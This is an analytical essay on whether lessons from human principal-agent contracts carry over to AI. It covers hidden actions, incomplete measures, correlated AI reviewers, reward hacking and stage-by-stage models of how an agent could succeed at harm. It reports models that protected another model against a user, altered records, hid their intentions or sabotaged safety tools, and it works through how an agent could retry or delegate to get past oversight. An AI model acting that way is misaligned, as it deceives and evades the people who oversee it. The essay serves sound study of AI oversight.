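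When Carlier and Davidson's essay appeared, Hanson restated the demand as a "mild burden of proof". He argued that real employers are often unaware of what their workers can do, and that if existing models missed large losses from this, economists would have every reason to write new ones. So either AI will create ignorance of a very different kind or scale from anything in human affairs, or its critics should be able to build models that economists would find useful. Carlier and Davidson had heard from economists that they would learn little from such models because the conclusions follow quickly from the assumptions. The reply was that the same is true of supply and demand.

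Some more recent models come closer to what both sides wanted. Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, study a principal who doesn't realise that they are ignorant. Over many jobs, the agent behaves as if it had only certain options. The principal concludes that there are no others and designs the contract that would be best if this were true. Suppose a software developer knows a shortcut that makes a £900 job cost only £100 worth of effort. The developer hides the shortcut and makes the job appear to cost £900. The client pays £900 and gains nothing, while the developer keeps the whole surplus of £800. (A developer who claimed £899 would do almost as well and give the client a reason to agree.)

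If the client can check how much effort a job takes, the developer can no longer overstate it, but can still hide options or waste effort. Deng and Li prove that the developer can then secure at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the largest possible surplus. In some cases the client's share is tiny. These rents are far from modest, so Hanson's general finding doesn't hold for every kind of ignorance. Yet the client never ends up with less than zero, because Deng and Li require the developer to deliver exactly the results the client expects, which rules out harmful surprises.

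A principal may also be slow to learn what it has overlooked. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025), a buyer is unaware of some of the costs a supplier might have. If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, suppliers with those costs reveal them, because otherwise they would get no business. If the buyer has overlooked only unusually low costs, no supplier mentions them. Efficient suppliers do better when the buyer takes them for ordinary ones, and ordinary suppliers would look worse by comparison. An agent with similar incentives would reveal its weaknesses but not its strengths.

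An older result is more encouraging for Hanson's side. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll studied a principal who knows some of the agent's actions and wants the best possible guarantee whatever other actions the agent may have. Liu (2022), in *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, explains that the best contract pays the agent a fixed share of output, and *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) includes the result as a theorem.

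The price report shows why a fixed share works. The agent can earn £200 from the public lists, so it will do something unforeseen only if that brings in at least £200. Its pay is a third of the output, so the output must be at least £600, and the shop keeps at least £400. In general, if the known action produces R and costs the agent c, and the agent's share is α, the principal is sure of at least

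(1 − α)(R − c/α)

This is largest when α = √(c/R), which is one third here. Liu extends the result to specialists hired one after another, whose options may grow from one to the next. A fixed share is still best. With two periods and a principal who initially knows only one action, the first specialist should get a larger share than in a single deal, because the specialist then loses more by concealing valuable actions.

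The shop can be guaranteed £400 and still lose £19,400, because the guarantee covers only the output that the two parties share. The break-in produced a good £900 report, but the £20,000 of damage fell outside the contract. An agent who had to pay a third of that damage would have stuck to the public lists. Unforeseen actions are much less dangerous when the contract measures everything the principal cares about.

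*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when it doesn't. In its example, a website that recommends content has four goals: advertising revenue, good engagement, variety and the well-being of its community. The site's total value is the sum of its scores on these goals. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100. The designers tell the AI to maximise only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two scores start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. As the AI shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four scores are 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two scores drop to zero.

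An AI too weak to get past the halfway point would have been better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under certain conditions, the principal can end up worse off by any amount if the neglected goals can sink low enough. In their model, people can avoid this by revising the AI's instructions at regular intervals, provided the AI accepts the revisions.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) goes further and gives conditions under which an agent that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe if it is capable enough. Random behaviour is safe in the paper's model. One example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid, where even getting a code change accepted takes considerable skill. Limiting the AI's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

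These two models are what Hanson asked for, since in both, greater ability can leave the principal worse off. But they give weaker support to the claim that a *few* superhuman abilities are enough to cause this. The agent in Marklund and colleagues' model knows its environment and chooses the best plan available. An AI that is superb at coding but poor at long projects doesn't fit that description, and it might be closer to the limited agent that benefits people.

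### Human level as the wrong threshold

AI might become dangerous before it matches humans at everything, contrary to a common assumption. Chess and Go provide some evidence for this, since programs won at both games without matching every human skill. The first chess computers to beat grandmasters probably had worse intuition about a position than their opponents, but made up for it by searching far more moves. Go programs that could defeat the best human players had a blind spot that an amateur later learned to exploit.

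An AI's weakness is therefore reassuring only if the harm requires the missing skill and no other skill can replace it. Claude's dull poetry course, for example, is poor evidence about whether an AI could break into a bank. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares AI's most consequential abilities with people's means of controlling them, and concludes that an AI can be hard to control without surpassing people in every area. A more limited system may be hard to control if people use it on a large scale or connect it to important decisions. The paper adds that a widening gap between ability and control doesn't prove that control has become inadequate.

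Morris and colleagues also think that very uneven AI could transform society long before AI matches people in every ability. A sudden jump in the ability to find software flaws, for example, might expose power grids or banks to attack before anyone had strengthened their defences. But they suspect that AI would need some minimum of general ability to have such effects. An AI with very poor memory or planning would probably have little effect on the world, however good it was at mathematics. Mollick's account of Fable 5.2 suggests that the leading models have passed any such minimum, though it doesn't show how much more ability a serious attack would require.

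An AI's weakness in one area can even make its strength in another more dangerous. Morris and colleagues use the term "Golem Problem", a name that recalls the powerful clay servant of Jewish legend, for an AI that has superhuman skill in a narrow field but too little common sense to use it safely. A human analyst who could break into the rivals' computers would almost certainly realise that the shop didn't want this. Employers rely on that understanding whenever they give an instruction without listing everything it forbids. An agent with the skill but not the understanding could choose the third row of the table without any bad motive, so lessons about conflicting interests offer little help with it.

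Morris and colleagues describe this as a possible risk and don't measure how common it is. Today's language models may not be golems in the full sense, since they can usually explain why burglary is wrong. The AI that made Mollick's poetry course could correct the course's faults when told about them, so it probably had much of the necessary knowledge and failed to apply it. The result for the shop would be the same whether an AI lacked the relevant knowledge or had it and didn't use it.

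### How large the losses might be

Carlier and Davidson conclude that the existing literature provides little evidence for or against the AI scenarios they considered, and they hope new models will help estimate AI's rents. Their criticism weakens Hanson's grounds for expecting modest losses, but it gives no reason to expect enormous ones, because economists' failure to model a danger is not evidence that the danger is large.

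Unforeseen actions can also be welcome, since an agent might find a cheaper or better way to do the job. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that a more capable agent will meet different problems and opportunities than its principal would. An agent whose aims are somewhat wrong may still be worth employing if the opportunities are good enough.

The shop owner could take both kinds of surprise into account. If p is the chance that the agent will find the harmful shortcut, delegating is worth 600 − 20,000p pounds on average, so it pays as long as p is below 3%. If there is also a 10% chance that the agent will discover something that earns the shop an extra £10,000, the limit rises to 8%. The owner can't get these probabilities from any theory of contracts, because they depend on what a particular AI can do and how often it does things its users would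 have forbidden. People can learn that only by testing the AI and watching it work.

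## The case for judging each lesson by the abilities it relies on

The shop owner would get a different result with another AI, or with the same AI in another job. Some people therefore prefer to ask what each lesson about human agents assumes. Auditing a bookkeeper works because the auditor can follow the accounts about as well as the person who wrote them. An equally brilliant auditor could check a brilliant bookkeeper, but auditing would fail even on a mediocre bookkeeper if the auditor couldn't read the accounts. On this intermediate view, a lesson about people carries over to AI where the relevant abilities compare in the way the lesson assumes, so Hanson could be right about some lessons and his critics about others.

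### Matching the control to the work

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, took a similar approach to human workers, asking whether a manager understands how the work produces the result and whether the manager can measure that result. In a tin can factory, the manager knows every step, so watching the workers and machines is enough. Nobody can write down what makes a good buyer for a fashion boutique, but the shop can count each buyer's sales and leftover dresses. The Apollo moon programme could be managed either by watching the work or by measuring the result, and because a single failure would have been so serious, hundreds of controllers watched every step.

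A research laboratory can't manage its scientists by prescribing their steps or measuring their results, because no list of steps leads reliably to a discovery and decades may pass before anyone recognises its value. Instead it uses what Ouchi calls "clan" control, which means picking people whose long training has given them the right values and then largely trusting them.

Mathematicians could use Lean to check the Riemann proof without following the work, which put the proof in the same position as the boutique. A company's long-term strategy is closer to the laboratory. But Ouchi was sorting jobs, and could assume that an ordinary person would do them. A researcher who has absorbed a laboratory's values also has common sense and a reputation to lose. Anyone applying the same controls to an AI has to check separately whether it has each of those traits.

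### Seven lessons and what they need

Only parts of this view come from published authors. The precedent for matching controls to conditions comes from Ouchi, and the accounts of norms and rewards below come from work on contracts. The choice of seven lessons, the wording of most of the conditions and the verdicts on present AI are reconstructed from what the models and practices assume about the two parties. In the table, "checkable work" means work that people can quickly and reliably test for success, such as code with good tests.

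| Lesson | What it needs | Does present AI meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the work | The watcher can follow what the agent does and keep pace with it | Partly. People can follow short, familiar work but not a 60,000-page proof |
| Reward results | The measure covers everything that matters, or the rest doesn't suffer when the agent pursues the measure | Often for checkable work, rarely for work that takes taste or years to judge |
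| Get a second opinion from a rival | The rival makes different mistakes and has a reason to report the agent's | Weakly, if the rival is another leading model |
| Keep control of something the agent needs | The agent can't get it elsewhere, and the principal can afford to withhold it | Often, but it varies with the access people give the AI |
| Threaten dismissal | The agent minds losing its place and can't resist, and a replacement would do better | Doubtful as a threat. Removal usually works, but a copy has the same faults |
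| Let shared norms fill gaps in instructions | The agent knows what others would condemn, notices when it matters and gives it weight | It usually knows, but doesn't reliably notice |
| Extend trust step by step | Success at small tasks predicts success at larger ones | Mainly when the tasks are very similar |

Watching the work gives a principal little control if they can't understand what they see. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. A director who signs a contract in a language they can't read has formal authority, but the translator may have much of the real authority. Mollick had the right to stop the agents that were building 3D worlds, but to use that right well he had to find out how their handbook was affecting the project.

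In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) use the same model to argue that a boss can sometimes do better by staying ignorant, because an agent who expects a well-informed boss to overrule it has less reason to investigate for itself. Staying ignorant is reasonable with a trusted expert but riskier with an AI that is excellent at gathering facts and poor at judging which of them matter, because such an AI needs the boss's judgment.

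When Truman dismissed MacArthur, he removed one general and warned the others. Switching off an AI also removes it, but deters other AIs only if they care about being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in the shorter published version of their paper, wrote that penalties imposed from outside, such as a refusal to hire someone again, "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context". Keeping control of something the agent needs doesn't depend on the agent fearing anything, but it protects people only while an AI's weaker abilities limit what it can do with its stronger ones.

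When we decide whether to extend trust, an AI's record on one kind of task is a poorer guide to its performance on another than a person's record would be. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest looking instead at whether an advanced AI asks for human advice. An AI loses more by being corrected if its aims differ from its user's, so a willingness to ask might be a sign of good aims. They note that an AI could get around this test by asking only about matters on which it expected to agree. Uneven abilities create another difficulty, because an AI that doesn't know it has gone wrong, like the one that built the poetry course, won't ask for help, whatever its aims.

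### Second opinions from similar models

Hanson's young monarch can ask one minister about another. A company that doubts an AI's plan can show it to a second AI, but a copy of the first will probably miss whatever the first missed. A rival company's model seems like a better choice.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three such rivals: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model judged which of two answers was better, for 400 pairs with a known correct choice. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Since the error rate was about 8%, when one model was wrong, another was wrong too about 60% of the time.

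Hossain and colleagues convert such figures into an equivalent number of independent judges. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three leading models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.56, were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because at this correlation the formula never exceeds 1/0.56, or about 1.8. Ten judges built from smaller models that anyone can download were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, since their errors had a correlation of only 0.21. Mixing strong and weak models gave the most independent evidence. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.8.

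However, more independent evidence doesn't always make a panel more accurate. On the 400 pairs, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. On a second set of 300 pairs, which concerned safety, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3% to the leading models' 68.0%. The leading models did little better than the small ones on that set, so variety may help most with questions that no model answers very well.

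Earlier work found the same pattern in older models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at pairs of models that had both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even if they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models grew more similar as they became more capable. Kim and colleagues noticed that a model marking other models' answers overrates weaker models, because it approves the mistakes they share. It also underrates stronger models, so an AI's strengths are the hardest thing for a weaker AI to review.

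*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises an objection to all such figures. Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one should expect, and even models that reason independently will tend to fail on the same hard questions. The objection applies especially to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. If three forecasters each give an event a 10% chance and it happens, all three are wrong in the same direction, even if they worked independently. Hossain and colleagues did try to adjust for difficulty, and on their main test the average correlation between leading models barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. But they measured difficulty by the errors of the small models, which may not show what is hard for the large ones.

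A rival minister also has a reason to look for faults, because exposing them might lead to a better job. An AI reviewer may have no such reason. In case studies on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes models that acted against a user's instructions to protect another model, and others that altered records or mislabelled a transcript. These cases show that such behaviour can happen, but they don't measure how often. For checkable work, a tool such as the proof checker Lean is a better source of second opinions, because its faults, if it has any, are unlikely to coincide with those of a language model.

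### Gaps in instructions

Lawyers and economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what should happen in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It has no clause about hurricanes that destroy the crop, or about rotten peas. Contracts have such gaps because nobody can foresee every event, writing clauses takes time, and a court can't always establish what happened.

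The same reasons apply to the reward functions that developers use to score an AI's behaviour in training. OpenAI once rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing video game, and the AI learned to circle around the targets that gave points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such gaps are mostly unavoidable, not just the result of careless design. They ask why incomplete contracts work so well between people.

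Their answer uses the example of a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. When a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A worker who knocked it over might have to pay for it, be fired, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Law and custom have in effect added a term to the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase.

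A rule against breaking vases wouldn't solve the problem, because few people would care about a vase if the boxes held equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, unless the vase was sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI that can predict what the people around it would condemn in a new situation, and that counts that condemnation against an action. They think developers could do this by building in a penalty for actions that the AI expects people to judge wrongful, a natural counterpart to guilt and shame.

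AI has since become good at this prediction, at least when someone asks for it. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* compared six language models with 320 people on 555 everyday situations, and the models estimated American norms much more accurately than the average person. But asking about a norm already reveals that one is relevant, whereas the worker had to notice the vase while thinking about boxes.

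People who know a norm usually notice when it applies, but an AI may not. Any of Mollick's agents could probably have explained, if asked, that an enormous handbook is a poor way to run a small creative project, but none of them said so. The lesson about shared norms therefore holds only when an AI recognises that an instruction has left something out. But instructions are most likely to have gaps in unusual work that calls for judgment, where AI is often weak.

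### When rewarding results backfires

If instructions leave gaps, a principal might prefer to reward good results and let the agent work out how to achieve them. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed how this can go wrong when the principal can measure only some parts of a job. Their standard example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on tested material and neglect pupils' curiosity and clear writing. In 1989 a South Carolina teacher went further and gave pupils the test answers.

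Suppose a homeowner hires a builder. The homeowner can measure progress against the schedule but can't measure care, such as attention to detail and helpful advice. Both are necessary, because a house that somebody built quickly and carelessly is worthless to this owner, and so is one that never gets built. Let a week's work be worth

£5 × (hours on care) × (hours on speed)

The builder is willing to work 40 hours a week for £1,000 and doesn't mind how the hours are split between the two tasks. Each hour beyond 40 is more unpleasant than the last, and working x extra hours is as bad for the builder as losing £x²/2. On a fixed wage, the homeowner can ask for 20 hours of each task. The work is then worth 5 × 20 × 20 = £2,000, and the homeowner gains £1,000 after paying the wage.

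Now the homeowner offers a bonus of £10 for each hour of progress on the schedule. Care earns no bonus, so the builder spends no time on it. The builder also works 10 extra hours, stopping there because an eleventh would cost more than the £10 it brings in. The 50 hours earn £500 in bonuses and the extra ones cost the builder £50, so the homeowner can cut the basic wage by £450 and leave the builder as well off as before.

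| Contract | Hours on care | Hours on speed | Value of work | Total pay | Homeowner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage of £1,000 | 20 | 20 | £2,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| £550 plus the bonus | 0 | 50 | £0 | £1,050 | −£1,050 |

The bonus makes the builder work harder and the schedule look excellent, but it leaves the homeowner £2,050 worse off. A smaller bonus wouldn't help, because in this model even a penny an hour draws the builder away from careful work. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best here, even if the builder doesn't mind risk and speed is measured perfectly. The result requires that the builder will do some work without a bonus, that the two tasks are equally tiring per hour, and that the neglected task is essential.

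Real jobs are usually less extreme, and a bonus may reduce the unmeasured work without ending it. Let m be the value of another hour of measured work, u the value of an hour of unmeasured work, and d the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. If the agent doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus becomes

bonus = m − d × u

Suppose an hour of measured work is worth £60 and an hour of unmeasured work is worth £80. If each extra measured hour takes half an hour from the unmeasured work, the best bonus is £20 per measured hour. If it takes three quarters of an hour, the best bonus is zero. If the tasks help each other, so that an extra measured hour adds a quarter of an hour of unmeasured work, the best bonus rises to £80. The lesson about rewarding results therefore depends on how the agent's tasks compete, as well as on how well anyone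 can measure them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider changing the job instead of the pay. An employer who can divide the tasks between two workers should give the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to the other, even if both are equally good at every task.

### Where training differs from pay

Wang and Huang (2026) apply this model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They replace the wage with an evaluation that scores some qualities of the AI's work but not others. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far the evaluation drives the AI's behaviour, as opposed to aims the AI shares with its designers. If the designers value a quality at w and the evaluation rewards it at r, the AI gives that quality a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w in its choices. If the evaluation does not score the quality, its weight is only (1 − λ)w.

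Suppose an AI has 100 units of effort to divide between two equally valuable qualities, and each quality equals the square root of the effort it receives. An even split gives the highest total quality, 14.14. Now suppose the evaluation covers only one quality, with r equal to w. When λ is 0.5, the AI puts 80 units into the measured quality and 20 into the other, and the total falls to 13.42. When λ is 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the total is 10.95.

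Wang and Huang prove that some loss is inevitable whenever λ is above zero and the evaluation misses something, but the loss can be small. At a λ of 0.1 the total is 14.12, a loss of about a tenth of one per cent. They also acknowledge that work on a measured quality can improve an unmeasured one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They expect the problem to grow as AI systems get more tools, because the tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and few developers will test them all.

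The comparison with pay fails because rewards in training change the AI itself. The homeowner's bonus buys effort for as long as it lasts, but the builder had preferences before it was offered and would still have them if it were withdrawn. Rewards in training affect what the AI tends to do later, when nobody is offering a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note in their longer version that people come with their own aims, while an AI's designer sets its goal. A conflict arises only when the goal the designer specified differs from the one the designer had in mind.

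This difference can make bad rewards more harmful. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, Anthropic reported in November 2025 on an experimental model that it had trained on real coding tasks. The model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. A builder who skimps on care to earn a bonus doesn't usually go on to sabotage safety equipment. The difference can also help, because an AI that has learned to take care may keep doing so in work that nobody measures. The multitask model can't account for either effect because its agent's tastes never change.

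A fixed wage has no obvious equivalent in training either. Developers who stop rewarding a task leave the AI with whatever tendencies its other training has produced, rather than freeing up willing effort as the homeowner did. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take narrower advice from the economists. A developer who can reward a self-driving car precisely for speed but only crudely for considerate driving may need to weaken the reward for speed so that it doesn't outweigh the reward for considerate driving. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes their paper as mostly a conceptual framework and sets out its own optimisation method. The warning about incomplete measures still applies to training, but figures such as the builder's bonus don't.

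### One agent with two jobs

A company that sells booking software to hotels might use one AI agent both to keep the software running and to draft the company's five-year strategy. If the agent is excellent at code but unreliable at judging which plans make sense, the seven lessons lead to different conclusions about the two tasks.

| Lesson | Running the software | Drafting the strategy |
|---|---|---|
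| Watch the work | Partly holds: engineers can read any one change but not hundreds a day | Partly holds: directors can read every page but can't see which options the agent left out |
| Reward results | Mostly holds for speed and reliability, less so for code that is easy to maintain | Fails: results take years and depend on luck |
| Get a second opinion | Holds if it comes from tests and other tools | Weak from another leading model, better from experienced people |
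| Keep control of something the agent needs | Holds only if staff can withdraw the agent's access | Holds while the directors really decide |
| Threaten dismissal | The threat is doubtful; removal needs a backup that works | The threat is doubtful; removal is easy |
| Let shared norms fill gaps | Holds for obvious cases, such as not deleting customers' bookings | Weak: much of the work consists of noticing what matters |
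| Extend trust step by step | Holds between similar changes | Weak: there are too few results to learn from |

The company can test the software far better than the strategy, but a bad software change can take effect before anyone has read it, while a bad strategy has no effect until the directors approve it.

The row on trust matters most when the agent does well. A year without a serious software failure is evidence about the agent's ability with software, not its judgment about strategy. The directors may still feel that it has earned a larger say in strategy, as a human engineer with the same record might. But they would also have seen the engineer's good sense in meetings and with customers.

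The two halves can also interfere with each other. Suppose the company has repeatedly retrained the agent to reduce outages, and is now considering a new product that would earn £2 million a year and cause extra outages costing £200,000. A strategist who weighed both figures properly would recommend the product. The agent might advise against it because its training has made it averse to outages, and its draft could be so well argued that the directors wouldn't notice the bias.

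Holmstrom and Milgrom would advise splitting the job. The company could give the strategy to a second agent with no access to the servers, which would limit the damage either could do. But a copy of the first agent would have the same aversion to outages, so the company would need a strategist without that training. The directors could also ask the sales staff what hotels want.

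## Whether weak abilities limit what strong ones can do

The booking company would have little to fear from an agent that writes excellent code but poor business plans if doing serious harm took both skills. The agent would still be dangerous if one break-in could ruin the company. People who trust in dependent specialists tend to picture catastrophe, or an AI's escape from human control, as a large project with many parts. Those who think human level is the wrong threshold picture something closer to a single break-in. A simple calculation shows what each side must assume.

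### A plan with one weak stage

Suppose a plan has five stages. An AI succeeds at four of them 99% of the time, and at the fifth only 10% of the time. If success at one stage has no bearing on success at another, the whole plan works with probability

0.99⁴ × 0.10 ≈ 0.096

or about 10%. Perfecting the four strong stages would add less than half a percentage point. It hardly matters whether the stages are really unrelated, because the answer stays between 6% and 10% however they are connected.

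A weak ability may be less of a restraint than it has seemed so far, because the agent may not have to do the weak stage itself and may get more than one try.

| How the agent handles the weak stage | Success at that stage | Success of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tries once by itself | 10% | 10% |
| Buys in or delegates the work | 80% | 77% |
| Takes a route that avoids the stage | not needed | 96% |
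| Tries up to 15 times, and failures cost nothing | 79% | 76% |
| Keeps trying, but each failure has a 20% chance of getting it stopped | 36% | 34% |

The last row uses a short formula. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and q is the chance that a failure leads someone to stop the agent, an agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p at 10% and q at 20%, the result is 0.10 / 0.28, or about 36%. If people stop the agent after half of its failures, the figure falls to 18%. A weak ability therefore protects people best when the agent can't get help, can't work around the weakness, and can't fail without people noticing.

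Predicting whether a weak ability will prevent a task also requires identifying the task's stages correctly. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges admits he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had assumed that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to do both by sight alone, after showing them more video demonstrations, so the robots' lack of touch did not rule out these tasks.

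### Long projects

Much of the recent evidence on whole projects comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance jobs. According to The Decoder, the index has 240 jobs from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, so the average job is worth $600. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of jobs on which the AI did at least as well.

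The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later scores of 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6 and then 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort. The increase from 2.5% to 41.3% is equivalent to going from 6 finished jobs to about 99.

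The stage model helps explain the jump. If every job consisted of five equally hard stages, the success rate at each stage would have had to rise from about 48% to 84%. Steady improvement at each stage can therefore look like a sudden jump in the success rate for whole jobs. By the same arithmetic, an agent that completes 41.3% of such jobs would get three in a row right about 7% of the time if nobody corrected it in between.

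The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models stronger scaffolding (the software through which a model uses tools and organises its work), so some of the gain may not come from the models themselves. The jobs are also tidier than most employment. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that they are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Unlike a freelancer working from a brief, a business owner has to decide what work needs doing and notice, sometimes months later, that an earlier decision was a mistake.

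Tests of running a business come closer to that, but the evidence is older. Vending-Bench, a deliberately simple business simulation from 2025, ran for a long time so that small errors could build up. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model had some runs that broke down and never recovered. Results varied widely from run to run, and the breakdowns had no clear link to how much text a model could hold in view at once. Margondai and colleagues see this as a lack of coherence more than a lack of average ability.

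A comparison of AI agents and human experts on research engineering found the same weakness. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when given two hours for each task, but the experts scored twice as high when given 32 hours. In TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with 175 tasks, the best agents finished about 30% without help.

All of these results come from models of 2025 or earlier, and the Remote Labor Index suggests that such figures go out of date quickly. Mollick's 3D worlds project is more recent evidence that long projects still go wrong, though it is only one project and Mollick was partly to blame. Fable 5.2 would probably run a simulated shop far better than its predecessors did, but it would be unwise to leave it in charge of a real one for a year.

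An erratic agent is also a bigger problem for a shopkeeper than for a criminal, because incoherence restrains an attacker only if the attacker can't try again. Suppose an agent becomes incoherent in 70% of its runs. A shop managed by that agent will probably fail, but a criminal who can start four separate runs and ignore the failures has a 76% chance that at least one stays coherent.

### Physical work

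AI abilities are uneven even within physical work. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put leading language models in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

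The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Every model walked the robot to its destination on every attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra played each melody on a toy piano without a mistake. But in 90 attempts at the dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

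That was a simulation, which may leave out some of the difficulties of real objects. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位, describes a test by the robotics company XDOF on real two-armed robots. The test has 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model was the first AI to tie a knot or unfold a T-shirt in this test. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

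Robots have higher success rates in factory work. Google DeepMind announced a new robot-control model in November 2026 (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, with 96% success. DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts this covered, how long they took or whether the robot kept pace with the line. At that rate, a robot that did the job 500 times in a shift would fail about 20 times, and a person nearby could correct the failures. A robot working alone somewhere unfamiliar would have no such help and would face a much wider range of tasks.

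Playground, a firm that evaluates robot models, has followed five sets of tasks since January 2025. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) reports that the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then from 25% to 43% in three months. Playground still describes robots as slow and most real-world tasks as unsolved. Physical work remains a weak point, and a plan that needs a robot to do many unfamiliar things in a row would probably fail. But robots are improving so quickly that an assessment from last summer would already be too reassuring.

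### A break-in without a weak stage

An AI does not need hands or much taste in poetry to break into a computer network. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that AISI spent five months building and securing it with a security firm's help.

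| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of a high success rate, because a model with a true rate of 78% would manage such a streak only about one time in twenty. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A British minister said nobody had expected a model to solve the test until the following year, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

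The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them. A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, which may have made an early stage easier or unnecessary. No human defenders took part, and AISI has said of its simulated networks in general that they lack defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. In the stage model, this means that q was zero and the models could fail any number of times. AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because behaviour it had not seen before suggests that the models' abilities go further. Even if that is true, it is unclear how often the models would succeed against a company whose staff were watching.

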